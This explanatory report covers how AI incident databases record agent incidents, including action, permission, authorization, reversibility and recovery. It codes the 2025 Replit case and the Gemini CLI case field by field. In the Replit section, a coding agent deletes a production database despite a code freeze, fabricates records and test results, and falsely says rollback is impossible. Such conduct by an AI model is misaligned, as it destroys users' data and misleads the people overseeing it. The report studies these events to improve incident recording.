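# Recording What AI Agents Did, What They Were Allowed to Do, and Whether It Could Be Undone

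## What incident databases recorded before mid-2025

An AI incident database is a public catalogue of events in which an AI system did harm or came close to doing it. The best known, the AI Incident Database, is modelled on the catalogues of software flaws that computer security specialists keep. It lets people look up old failures in the hope that they will be less likely to repeat them. Its editors define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system. By early 2025 they had entered more than 750 incidents and over 3,000 reports about them, according to Paeth, Atherton and colleagues in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*.

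One event can produce dozens of news stories, so the editors gather all the reports of it into a single incident record. Coders then read the reports and assign a fixed value to each field of the record, such as the year, the sector, the number of people injured, and whether a human was watching the system. This coding follows written rules, called a codebook (or "taxonomy" in the database), and lets researchers count and compare events that journalists described in very different ways. But coders know only what the reports contain. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, found that more than 99 percent of the database's reports were English-language articles, and noted that reports often lack technical detail because developers rarely publish any.

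### Agents and the four facts

Most of the systems in the older records steer cars, recognise faces or rank videos. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. A tool is anything the agent uses to act on the world, such as a command line, a mailbox, a wallet or a web service. Many tools require a credential, meaning a password, key or token that gives access to a system.

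In an invented case, an office worker tells an AI agent on Monday morning to tidy one folder on the company's shared drive. The agent runs under the worker's login, which has permission to delete anything on the drive, and it deletes the whole drive. On Wednesday the IT staff restore the files from Sunday night's backup, but whatever people wrote on Monday morning is lost.

Someone who wants to learn from this event needs four facts. The action is what the agent did through a tool, which was to delete every file on the drive. This is separate from the harm that followed (two days without files) and from the agent's own account, which might well have been that it had finished tidying the folder. Permission is what the agent was technically able to do with the accounts, keys and tools it could reach, which included deleting the drive. Reversibility is whether a way to restore the earlier state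 existed when the agent acted. Sunday's backup could restore everything except Monday's work. Recovery is what people actually restored, who did it and how, how long it took and what it cost.

Permission is easy to confuse with authorization, which is what the user or owner had said the agent might do. The worker authorized the agent to tidy one folder, but the login permitted it to destroy the drive. A report that the agent "had access" doesn't show what it was authorized to do, and a report that it "ignored instructions" doesn't show what its login permitted. The two problems need different fixes, since a narrower login would have stopped this deletion however the agent interpreted its instructions. Reversibility and recovery also differ, because a company can have a good backup and fail to restore it, or have none and get its files back from a colleague's laptop.

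Newspapers will rarely supply all of this. If a story describes the deletion but never mentions a backup, the correct entry is "unknown", which means that the sources do not say. Entering "no backup" would make up a fact, and leaving the field blank would hide whether anyone looked. "Unknown" also has to be kept separate from "no" and "none". An early codebook from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, did not fully do this. It recorded lives lost as "false" whenever there was no evidence of a death, and the AI Incident Database lists 92 incidents under "false" and 8 under "true". This rule does little damage for deaths, because reporters nearly always mention them. They do not routinely mention backups or access rights, so the same rule would produce many false negatives in those fields.

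Better reporting would reduce the number of unknowns, but Paeth and colleagues point out that even a legal duty to report would leave some, because a company may not have logged what its system did or may have lost the logs.

### When two coders disagree

Two people can read the same story under the same rules and enter different values, so CSET had two annotators classify every incident independently, followed by peer review. The annotators disagreed most over harms that cannot be observed directly. In one case, an AI camera at a Scottish football club kept following the referee's bald head instead of the ball, and it is debatable whether the fans or the referee suffered harm or only a nuisance. Paeth and colleagues report, without giving figures, that rewriting the definitions and adding examples reduced the variation between annotators but did not eliminate it.

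The usual figure is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of records on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned values at random, keeping their own overall proportions. Suppose two coders answer yes or no to "could the action be undone?" for 50 records. Both answer yes on 20 records and both answer no on 15. Only coder A answers yes on 5, and only coder B does on 10. They agree on 35 of the 50 records, so pₒ is 0.70. Coder A answered yes 50 percent of the time and coder B 60 percent, so the probability of agreeing by chance is 0.5 × 0.6 for yes plus 0.5 × 0.4 for no, which makes pₑ 0.50. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is full agreement.

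Agreement of 70 percent sounds much better than a kappa of 0.40, which corrects for agreement by chance. The gap between the two measures widens when nearly every record has the same value. If two coders each mark 90 of 100 records "unknown" and the other 10 "known", they would be expected to agree on 82 percent by chance. If they actually agree on 88 percent, kappa is only 0.33. Fields about agents' access and backups are likely to be mostly "unknown" too.

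### Four codebooks

Before mid-2025, someone classifying an incident involving an AI agent could use one of three general schemes for AI incidents or a much older scheme from computer security.

CSET's second codebook, which grew out of Hoffmann and Frase's 2023 framework, focuses on harm. It defines an AI harm as one in which an entity experienced a harm event (harm that happened) or a harm issue (harm that could reasonably have happened) directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. The fields listed on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page include deaths, injuries, sector, location and the involvement of minors. One field, autonomy level, describes the system's behaviour at the time using three values: the system operates with no simultaneous human oversight, a human observes and can override it in real time, or a human actively chooses whether to follow its advice.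 CSET applied the scheme to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024.

The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme classifies the technical causes of AI incidents. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) gave coders three lists of tags, covering what the system was for, how its makers built it, and what went wrong technically. News reports usually state the system's goal but rarely explain its technology, so coders have to infer the methods and failures. They look up which technologies and failures were involved in earlier incidents with the same goal, consult experts, and then tag the new incident. Each tag is marked "known" (nearly certain) or "potential" (more likely than not), with a supporting snippet from the report and room for the coder's reasoning. In the first batch of 41 incidents, 51 percent of the tags were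 "potential".

That is a careful way to record a guess, but it relies on precedents, and there were few for agents. Among the tags the database displays for known goals, autonomous driving is the most common with 37 incidents, followed by face recognition with 24. Code generation appears once, as a potential goal.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, wanted an incident reporting form that any country could use. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), Perset, Aranda and Rispal kept 29 of the 88 criteria they found in four existing resources, one of them a portal for product recalls. They kept ten because at least three of the resources included them, and the other 19 because they added something the ten lacked. Only seven are mandatory: title, description, the AI system's relation to the incident, details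 of the person submitting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The optional ones include the system's maximum autonomy level, the quantity of harm and "action(s) taken".

The computer security scheme is VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, which the telecoms company Verizon uses in its reports on security incidents. A VERIS record describes who acted (actor), what they did (action), what they affected (asset), and whether that asset lost confidentiality, integrity or availability (attribute). VERIS's *Threat Actions* page defines seven categories of action: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. The record also has a timeline, with points for the first compromise, the discovery and the "containment/restoration".

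### The shared drive, coded four times

The table gives plausible entries for the invented deletion, assuming that the coder knows the whole story.

| Scheme | Entries | Facts kept | Facts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | AI system: yes. Link to harm: yes. Physical objects: no. Autonomy: level 1. Tangible harm: open to dispute | Action, in the free-text description | Permission, reversibility, recovery |
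| Goals, Methods and Failures | Known goal: file organisation (a new tag). Potential technology: Transformer. Potential failure: Unsafe Exposure or Access | Action, in a snippet; a hint of permission | Reversibility, recovery |
| OECD | Relation: direct cause. Harm: economic/property. Autonomy: high-action. Actions taken: remediation | Action, in the description; the kind of recovery | Permission, reversibility |
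| VERIS | Actor: internal, end-user. Action: error or misuse. Asset: file server. Attribute: availability. Restoration: Wednesday | Action, as a category; part of permission; the time of recovery | Reversibility |

All four can record the action, but mostly in free-text descriptions, so a researcher who wanted every case of an agent deleting files would have to search those descriptions word by word. VERIS is better at recording the deletion itself. The Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* explains that losses of availability in VERIS include deletion and destruction. But the known kinds of actor in VERIS are external, internal and partner, and an agent using an employee's login does not clearly fit any of them. The easiest course is to copy the lost-laptop example in VERIS's *Topic Specific Guidance*, where the actor is an internal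 end-user and the action is an error, but the record would then suggest that the employee had deleted the files.

The AI schemes record almost nothing about permission. Their autonomy level is not a substitute, because it describes how closely a human supervises the system. A closely supervised agent with an administrator's key can delete a company's data if its supervisor carelessly approves one action, which an unsupervised agent with read-only access could not do. The failure tag "Unsafe Exposure or Access" is more relevant, but it gives a cause without recording which folders the agent could reach or through whose account.

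VERIS is the best suited to this case because it separates two categories of action by how the actor got access. In misuse, the actor "was granted access/privileges (and used them inappropriately)". In hacking, the actor obtained the access illegitimately. Misuse therefore covers permission without authorization, as in the shared-drive case, and it need not be malicious. But error fits as well, since it covers anything done "incorrectly or inadvertently". For a human employee, the coder would choose between the two by asking what the person meant to do, but it is hard to see how a coder could learn that about an agent from a news report. VERIS allows several actions per incident, so a coder can enter both, but the record then no longer separates a slip from an overstep. If the agent had instead found an administrator's password in a stray file and used it, the incident could arguably be coded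 as hacking too. The same deletion can therefore change category depending on how the agent got a credential, a detail that reports easily leave out.

In VERIS, the Error category includes misconfigurations but excludes things done "intentionally or by default" that later prove unwise. If the company gave every agent its user's full rights as a standard setting, that decision would not count as an error, even though it made the deletion possible.

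No scheme has a field for reversibility. A 2023 OECD stocktaking paper listed it as a possible dimension of harm, as Paeth and colleagues note, but the 29 criteria of 2025 do not include it. The 2023 paper also meant whether the harm could be reversed, not whether anyone could undo the action. For example, restoring a drive on Wednesday does not recover a contract that the company lost on Tuesday because a document was missing.

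When a database has no field for whether files came back, their return affects how coders fill in other fields. A drive that returns after two days could be coded as a deletion or an interruption, and VERIS counts both as losses of availability. The choice is harder under CSET's codebook, which limits tangible harm to physical injury, financial loss and physical damage, though damage to infrastructure can include "diminished capability". One coder might therefore record two days without files as a harm event, while another, finding no mention of cost and nothing broken, might record no tangible harm. The categories for intangible harm don't help much, because they cover only detrimental content, discrimination and violations of rights. Kappa would be lower because of a flaw in the codebook.

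Recovery is recorded somewhat better. The OECD's "action(s) taken" field covers what the developer or deployer did in response, not what the agent did, and its options are prevention, mitigation, ceasing and remediation. The restoration from backup counts as remediation, and free text can hold the details, but the field is optional and has no prompt for time or cost. VERIS records the time, but it defines "containment/restoration" as the point at which the incident is either contained or fully repaired. If the worker stopped the agent on Monday at ten and the files were restored on Wednesday, both times are valid answers, so an analyst comparing recovery times across incidents could unknowingly compare containment in one with full repair in another.

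The schemes differ just as much in how they treat information missing from the sources. CSET's codebook tells annotators to enter "maybe" in some fields, "unclear" or "unsure" in others, and to leave at least one blank. Six of the OECD's criteria are checkboxes, where an empty box may mean "no" or "unknown". VERIS has explicit values for unknowns, including one for an actor of unknown kind. For the disclosure of data it adds the value "potentially", which VERIS's *Security Attributes* page applies to a lost, unencrypted laptop. Its tools include a script that inserts "unknown" where a record would otherwise be invalid, but an "unknown" from the script looks the same as one from a coder who searched every report and found nothing.

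### The codebooks in 2026

None of the AI schemes appears to have added a field for permission or reversibility since then. CSET stopped annotating in June 2024, and in August 2026 the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page still showed the same three levels of autonomy. In July 2026, the database's *GMF* page covered known and potential goals, technologies and failures, each with snippets and discussion, but had nothing on access rights or restoration. "Unsafe Exposure or Access" had become the second most common known failure, with 47 incidents. In September, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) found that the general AI repositories still did not consistently require the combination of autonomy, tool capability and other agent-specific facts.

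MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, a newer descendant of the CSET scheme, covers harm in more detail. It uses a language model to rate each incident in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the ratings still do not separate "none" from "not mentioned", a problem that also existed with human coders.

The most promising change would be to record the order of events, which VERIS's maintainers have only raised as a possibility for version 2.0. Their notes for version 1.4 concern the hierarchy of existing fields. An agent incident is usually a sequence in which someone grants access, the agent acts, someone notices, and someone restores what was lost. If the order were recorded, an analyst could at least see whether the backup came before the deletion.

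## July 2025: the Replit database deletion, coded field by field

In July 2025 an AI agent emptied the database of an app it was helping to build. The app's owner, Jason Lemkin, posted about the project almost every day, so the order of events is unusually easy to follow. Coding the case is harder, because many of the first reports repeated the agent's statement that the data was gone for good, although Lemkin had it back within about two days.

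Lemkin is an investor who founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people starting software businesses. Replit sells a platform on which users describe the software they want and an AI agent writes it. Its users call this "vibe coding". Lemkin's app was a front end for a database of business contacts, and both ran on Replit.

### From the prototype to the rollback

The fullest dated account is The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). On 12 July Lemkin blogged that he had built a prototype in a few hours. By 17 July he was calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, and had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan in three and a half days of work on his latest project. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

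At some point Lemkin ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the standing instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and Analytics India Magazine adds that it was in a directive file. Fast Company interviewed Replit's chief executive about the case. According to its account, as quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin gave the freeze order and later returned to the project to find every record erased.

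On 18 July he told his followers that he and the agent had rewritten the app's core pages the day before, and that the agent had then deleted the production database, the live database that real users depend on. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces his posts. When he questioned the agent, it replied that it had run database commands without permission, had "panicked", and had wiped the records of "1,206 executives and 1,196+ companies". At his request it rated the severity of its actions at 95 out of 100. It also said it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, was impossible.

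On 19 July Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". He then went back to building. On 20 July he complained that nobody could enforce a code freeze on Replit, and by his account the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted the complaint.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied on X the same day. His post, reproduced in SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), confirmed that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. He wrote that over the weekend Replit had started giving apps separate databases for development and production. He also mentioned backups and a one-click restore of the whole project. Fortune reported on 23 July that Replit was developing a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without letting it change anything. NDTV quotes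 Masad's promise of a refund and a postmortem.

Lemkin's company, SaaStr, later published its own account, *Replit’s New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. It lists one more change, which is relevant to the agent's false statement. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback during the incident, and the new release gave it access.

### The coded record

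In the table, confidence is high if parties with different interests agree on a value or if the outcome proves it. Confidence is medium if the value depends on one person with direct knowledge, and low if it depends on the agent's own account.

| Field | Value | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the deletion | 17 July 2025, or the following night | Lemkin's post of 18 July describes "yesterday" (LatestLY) | Medium |
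| Action: deletion | Deleted the records in the app's database | Masad: the agent "deleted data from the production database" (SFist) | High |
| Command used | A "push" to the database | The agent's messages (Analytics India Magazine) | Low |
| Amount deleted | 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies | SaaStr's account, with the same figures as the agent's message | Medium |
| Action: invented data | Created a database of 4,000 fictional people | Lemkin's video on LinkedIn (The Register) | Medium |
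| Action: false test results | Misreported a unit test | Lemkin: the agent was "lying about our unit test" (The Register) | Medium |
| Permission | Could change and delete live data | The agent "had direct access to production databases" (SaaStr); Masad's post agrees | High |
| Authorization | None for any change | "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" (Tom's Hardware) | Medium |
| Reversibility, as the agent described it | Irreversible | Lemkin: "It said it was impossible in this case" (The Register) | High that the agent wrote this |
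| Reversibility | Reversible | Lemkin, 19 July: "the rollback did work" (The Register) | High |
| Recovery: what came back | The database; unknown whether every record | "Our eventual successful data recovery" (SaaStr) | High |
| Recovery: by whom and how | Lemkin, with Replit's rollback feature | Lemkin recovered the data "manually" (Fortune) | Medium |
| Recovery: time | About two days at most | Lemkin's posts of 18 and 19 July | Medium |
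| Recovery: cost | Unknown | Masad's promise of a refund names no sum (NDTV) | Not applicable |

The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 18 July, the day Lemkin announced it. He wrote that it happened at the end of the previous day, and another of his posts leaves open the possibility that it happened between two working sessions. A difference of one day hardly matters here, but it would if a backup ran every midnight.

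How much Lemkin or Replit spent on recovering the data is unknown. CPO Magazine's *Replit AI Meltdown Trashes Vibe Coding Project Amid Data Wipe* reports that the episode cost Lemkin hundreds of dollars in platform credits, which could be mistaken for the recovery cost. But he had spent $607.70 by 17 July, before he reported any deletion, so that money paid for building the app.

### One deletion and two other actions

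Several accounts merge the invented data with the deletion. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a summary from a monitor that collects news about AI incidents and classifies it automatically, describes the agent as fabricating data to cover up the deletion. Lemkin instead wrote that the agent kept "covering up bugs and issues" with fake data and fake reports, and The Register's chronology places this complaint before the deletion. Neither outlet gives a date for the creation of the 4,000 fictional people. A coder can therefore record that the agent invented data, but the posts don't support recording that it did so to hide the deletion.

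The two actions need separate entries because their other fields differ. Creating records of fictional people can be undone by deleting them, provided someone can tell which ones are fictional, but undoing the deletion of real contacts requires a saved copy. A single reversibility value for the whole incident would hide this difference.

Whether the false test results count as an action depends on how the agent reported them. If it wrote invented results into a file, it acted through a tool. If it only told Lemkin in the chat that a unit test (a small automatic check that one piece of code works) had passed, it made a false statement but took no action. His post mentions "fake reports" and lying about a test, so the case may include both an action and a false statement. The table lists the test results as an action, but a stricter coder could fairly move them to a field for the agent's statements.

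Reports also disagree about what the agent deleted. NDTV reported that Lemkin had accused it of deleting a code base. The headline of Gil's article, *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, also refers to a codebase, but the text correctly refers to the production database. The difference affects the recovery fields because programmers usually keep old versions of code, while many small projects don't keep old versions of data. Lemkin and Masad, who were in a position to know, both wrote "database".

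"Production" is less certain. The Stack called it a rather grand word for a pet project that Lemkin had put together in days to test Replit's abilities. SaaStr describes the contents as live business data but also explains that development and the live app shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised. The safest entry is "the app's only database, in use for development and live data", because none of these accounts says how many people were using the app, and the entry is true whatever the number.

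It is also unclear how the deletion began. In the agent's account, it saw an empty database, panicked, and ran a push that it assumed would be safe. (A push usually applies a changed structure to a database, and can destroy data if the new structure has no place for it.) If the database was already empty, something other than the push had removed the records. Otherwise, the agent had misread a query result. SaaStr repeats the agent's version without resolving this. Masad confirmed that the agent deleted the data, but not which command deleted it.

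The count of lost records may rest entirely on the agent's own confession. Tom's Hardware attributes "1,206 executives and 1,196+ companies" to that confession, and SaaStr later printed the same two numbers, including the plus sign. The table lists the count as "medium" because SaaStr could have checked the figures once it had the data back. But SaaStr may have copied them, since someone who had counted the restored companies would probably not have needed a plus sign.

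### The freeze was an instruction

SaaStr blames the agent's direct access to live data during development, and Replit's Masad conceded the same point by promising to separate the databases "to prevent this categorically." When Lemkin imposed the freeze by telling the agent to stop making changes, he withdrew its authorization to make them, but its permission was unchanged because it still had that access.

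The "code freeze" on Replit was an instruction to the agent, so it belongs under authorization. A coder who reads the term in a news story could easily mistake it for a technical lock, because at many software companies a freeze is partly enforced by the system that publishes code, which refuses changes until someone lifts the freeze. On Replit, an entry under permission such as "access restricted during freeze" would be false.

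The evidence for authorization is somewhat weaker. Lemkin published screenshots but, as The Stack points out, not his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Anyone re-running the case, as researchers did with newer models in autumn 2026, lacks those details. His posts describe the agent rewriting core pages on the day of the deletion, evidently with his approval. The freeze must have begun after that work or been lifted for it, and the sources give no time for either.

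The agent's confession is poor evidence of what its instructions were, because it was a reply to a leading question. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin had asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action ..." The question already contained every element of the answer, and language models often go along with the way a user frames a question.

It is also unclear what Lemkin was forbidding when he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, the most quoted detail of his account. SaaStr links the warnings to the code freeze. In The Register, the quotation comes from a video about the agent's other errors and directly follows the mention of the 4,000 fictional people, so he may have been telling the agent not to invent data. Both actions were unauthorized on either reading, but a coder who enters "eleven warnings" as evidence for the deletion should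 note the doubt.

### Gone, or not gone

Lemkin reported on 19 July that the rollback had worked. Analytics India Magazine had said that the operation could not be reversed and that the agent's own logs confirmed this. These "logs" were apparently the agent's chat messages, which Lemkin had posted as screenshots. The language model composed those messages afterwards, in reply to an angry user, so they are only claims and not the real evidence that a log written automatically while the system ran would have been.

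The error continued to appear after it was corrected. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, published five days after Lemkin's post, still described a deletion without rollback. The error has lasted longest in incident databases, including the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the entry researchers are most likely to count.

| Source | Date | Description of the loss | Recovery |
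|---|---|---|---|
| The Register | About 20 July 2025 | Database deleted | Reported, in Lemkin's words |
| Tom's Hardware | 20 July or soon after | "Destroyed all production data", in the agent's words | Not mentioned |
| Fortune | 23 July 2025 | Data on more than 1,200 executives wiped out | Reported |
| Digital Watch | 24 July 2025 | Deleted "without warning or rollback" | Ruled out |
| SFist | 26 July 2025 | Database deleted | Reported |
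| CPO Magazine | Undated | All the user's work "irrevocably" deleted | Ruled out |
| AI Incident Database | As of September 2026 | "Significant data loss" | Implied |
| OECD | As of November 2026 | "Permanent data loss" | Ruled out |

Record 1152 is inconsistent about whether the data was permanently lost. Its title describes the incident as "leading to loss of production data", and its description mentions significant data loss. But the description also faults the agent for "delaying recovery" by claiming that rollback was impossible, which makes sense only if there was a recovery. The editors had evidence of the recovery, because The Register's report is one of the five attached to the record. A researcher who searched the database's descriptions for irreversible losses would probably still count this case.

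The record has no field that could have exposed the contradiction. The only taxonomy applied to it is MIT's, and a machine assigned the values. They attribute the incident to a lack of capability or robustness, and classify it as caused by AI, unintentional, and occurring after deployment. The same values would apply if the data had never been recovered.

"Significant data loss" is defensible if it refers to changes discarded by the rollback. According to Replit's documentation, as The Stack quoted it in July 2025, a rollback returns the app to a checkpoint and discards every later change, including changes to the database. Some of Lemkin's recent work may have disappeared that way, though no account gives an amount. The word "permanent" in the OECD's entry has no similar justification. An accurate description would be that the agent deleted the database, a rollback restored it, and it is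 unclear from the sources whether anything was missing afterwards.

Reversibility is one of the few fields that a later event can settle. If someone restored the data, it was possible to restore it, whatever anyone believed at the time. But a lack of recovery doesn't show that a deletion was irreversible. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer and started again from scratch, nothing would have been recovered, yet the deletion would still have been reversible. SaaStr writes that the false information "nearly prevented data recovery". If it had, the correct record would have listed "reversible" next to "nothing recovered", even though that combination looks like a mistake.

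### Who restored the data

The accounts agree that the data was recovered but differ on who recovered it. According to Fortune, Lemkin recovered it "manually". In *Remediation*, an essay on what should happen after an agent fails, Vanlightly writes that Lemkin ignored the agent's advice and performed the rollback himself. Fast Company wrote that "Replit was able to recover Lemkin's data", and SFist wrote that Replit had confirmed that the data was restored from backup. Lemkin's statement that "the rollback did work" doesn't specify who ran it.

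These accounts are mostly compatible. Replit built the rollback feature and stored the saved states, and Lemkin could have used the feature without the company's help. A reporter who spoke to Masad might reasonably credit Replit, and one who spoke to Lemkin might credit him. "Manually" would then mean that he did it himself, without the agent. The dates support this version, since Lemkin reported the recovery on 19 July, a day before Masad's public reply, which begins "We saw Jason's post". But Replit's support staff may have helped in private before then, so the table lists Lemkin with medium confidence.

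How the data was recovered matters more than who gets the credit. If a user can undo a deletion with one click, so can the next user who knows about the option, but if a Replit engineer had to retrieve a backup, recovery depends on the company's goodwill and how busy its staff are. A single field reading "restored: yes" would not distinguish these cases. It would be better to have two short fields, one for which person or organisation restored the data and one for how, each allowing "unknown" as a value.

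### Rules for the next case

A coder should never fill in a reversibility or recovery field from the agent's statement alone. The statement should have its own field, because false claims about recovery can do harm and researchers will want to count them. The Replit agent had no access to the documentation that described rollback, so it had no sound basis for saying that rollback was impossible. Replit attributed the claim to "hallucination", according to SFist. Vanlightly argues more generally that an agent that has lost track of a system's real state may be equally unable to repair it. The agent's admissions need the same caution. It told Lemkin that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", but he had been working with it for nine days, so this can be true only if the contact data was much older than the app.

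It also helps to trace a claim to its source before counting the outlets that repeat it. Most of the early articles drew on the same posts by Lemkin, many of which were screenshots of the agent's output. Five such reports can amount to a single source, and on whether rollback was possible, that source was the agent.

Every value also needs a date. On 18 July the correct entry for reversibility was "unknown", with a note that the agent called the deletion irreversible. From 19 July it was "reversible". If entries are dated, readers can see why someone who correctly entered "unknown" on the first day differs from a later coder. Otherwise, the difference would lower Cohen's kappa and look like carelessness.

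The date of the documentation also matters. In July 2025, a rollback on Replit covered the app's only database. Replit's *Development and production* now describes a separate production database for each published app. According to *Data recovery*, rolling back to a checkpoint restores the development database, the code, and the agent's memory, while scheduled backups come only with certain paid plans. A coder who used these 2026 pages to decide whether the 2025 deletion was reversible would be relying on a description of a different system.

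When someone reports a recovery, editors should update the record and keep the old value visible with its date. Record 1152 went at least fourteen months without this update. News coverage is part of the reason, because a deletion makes headlines but a successful rollback gets only a sentence in a later article, often one about something else. Editors who wait for a new report about the recovery may never see one. A second review at a fixed time, perhaps a month after the incident, would have caught the recovery, and the coder would only have had to reread the reports already attached.

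### The Gemini files that were never deleted

A few days after Lemkin's posts, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security firm Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. He asked it to move the files from earlier experiments into a new folder. Afterwards, he could find neither the folder nor the files. Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025) quotes the agent's reply at length. The agent wrote "I have lost your data" and called the failure irreversible.

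In an analysis written with the help of AI, Gupta argued that the command to create the folder had failed and that Windows then renamed each file to the same name, so each one overwrote the last. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) repeated this as fact and reported that all but one file was permanently gone. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) classified the event as an incident, citing "irreversible data loss".

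Programmers on the forum Hacker News doubted the theory, in a discussion that the site frontpage reproduces. One noted that Windows gives an error instead of moving several files onto a single file. Another pointed out that the last file should still have been on the desktop if the theory were right. The final comment quotes a correction Gupta posted on GitHub, where Google takes bug reports for the tool: "I did find these files in the C:\ root upon a deeper search." The agent had moved them to the top level of his hard drive, and he apologised for raising the alarm.

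Early reports of the Replit case described the action correctly but were wrong about whether it could be undone. In this case, they were also wrong about the action. The correct entry for the action is that the agent moved files to the wrong place, and the entry for recovery is that their owner found them. The agent's long apology also included an accurate statement that it had sent the files "to an unknown location". The agent added that security limits kept it from searching outside the project folder. If that was so, its tools could move files to places where it could not look for them. This belongs in the permission field and would explain why the agent reported a loss.

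Coders have Gupta's correction, that he had found the files, second-hand from a quotation in a forum comment. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* notes that his original GitHub post has since disappeared, so medium confidence seems right. In June 2026, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* still described Gemini CLI as having permanently deleted the files, although the editors' note below the description links to GitHub issue 4586, where Gupta had posted the correction.

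## August 2025: a first proposal for what agent incident reports should contain

A month after the Replit deletion, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) published *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, which sets out what a report on an agent incident should contain and what the companies involved should keep in case someone investigates. The evidence it lists would have settled most of the doubts about the Replit deletion. The researchers probably did not have that incident in mind, because the web pages they cite have access dates from May 2025, before it happened.

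The paper mainly aims to explain why incidents happen, and it sorts the causes into three groups, borrowing from the "human factors" methods of aviation safety. System factors come from how a company built the agent, including its training data and its scaffolding, the ordinary code that passes text between the language model, the user and the tools. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in what the agent did, such as overlooking an error message, though the paper stresses that the term doesn't imply a human-like mind. In the Replit case, the agent's access to live data would be a contextual factor, and misreading a query result would be a cognitive error.

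To find out which causes applied, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about the tools.

### Logs and documentation

An activity log records every input and output of each part of the agent, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's prompts, any web pages the agent read, the model's reasoning, its actions, and the results the tools returned. Timestamps and session identifiers put the entries in order. Such a log would have shown the exact wording of Lemkin's code freeze order, when he gave it, and the command that emptied his database.

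A model writes its reasoning traces while working out what to do, before it acts, so they are better evidence than the confession Lemkin got from the Replit agent after the deletion. But Ezell and colleagues caution that the traces don't always match the process that produced the action. If the agent had mentioned an empty database in its trace just before the deletion, that would have supported its later story without proving it.

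For the system, a report should name the exact model and version, link to any public documentation, and list settings that are safe to disclose, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Developers should keep the more sensitive material, including training details and a log of changes. Where a tool has public documentation, the proposal suggests linking to an archived copy from the time of the incident. With such a copy, readers would not have to judge the 2025 rollback by Replit's 2026 help pages.

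### What the tool allowed and what the agent did

The list of tool information matters most for coding. The table shows the relevant items and the prompts from the activity log. The paper does not use the fields named in the last column, so the matches are an interpretation.

| Item | Where it goes | Field it helps to fill |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the tool makes possible | Report | Permission |
| Data and services the tool opens up | Report | Permission |
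| Whether the tool needs a key, login or billing details | Report | Permission |
| Actions the agent used or attempted | Developer's files | Action |
| How the agent gained access | Developer's files | Permission, sometimes authorization |
| The tool's state before, during and after | Developer's files | Action, reversibility, recovery |
| Errors during the interaction | Developer's files | Action |
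| The user's and developer's prompts | Developer's files, with a redacted version in the report | Authorization |

A mailbox tool may let an agent read, send and delete messages. If the agent sends one message, the action is sending, but the permission covers all three. News stories often include only the action. From a story that an agent deleted some mail, readers can tell that it could delete mail, but not what else it could have done.

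"Attempted" covers calls that failed, and the record of errors shows which ones did. Gupta's theory about his missing Gemini files depended on whether a command to create a folder had failed, which an error code would have shown. Under the proposal, reports would also describe what the agent was "likely trying to achieve" with its calls. Coders should record this separately from the calls themselves, since two people can agree that an agent ran a command and disagree about why.

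The three permission items in the report still don't show what the agent was allowed to do. For example, a database program can delete tables, but an agent that uses it with a read-only login can't. The report would include the fact that the program needs a login, but not what the login allowed. Ezell and colleagues list "the permissions and accounts" that users give their agents only among the details that developers could ask users to volunteer. A coder would therefore have the fact they most need for the permission field only if the user chose to provide it.

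The proposal gives four examples of how an agent got access to a tool: the tool had no access requirements, the user supplied credentials, the developer supplied them, or the agent created its own account. Replit's agent got its database access from the platform, while the agent in the shared-drive example used a worker's login. An account the agent created is harder to deal with, because its owner may not know it exists, and closing it would be part of the recovery. None of the four examples covers an agent using a password it found in a stray file, which VERIS might class as hacking, but the list is open, so a coder could add that as a fifth. The list also describes access to a tool as a whole, whereas *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) later proposed recording the identity behind each tool call.

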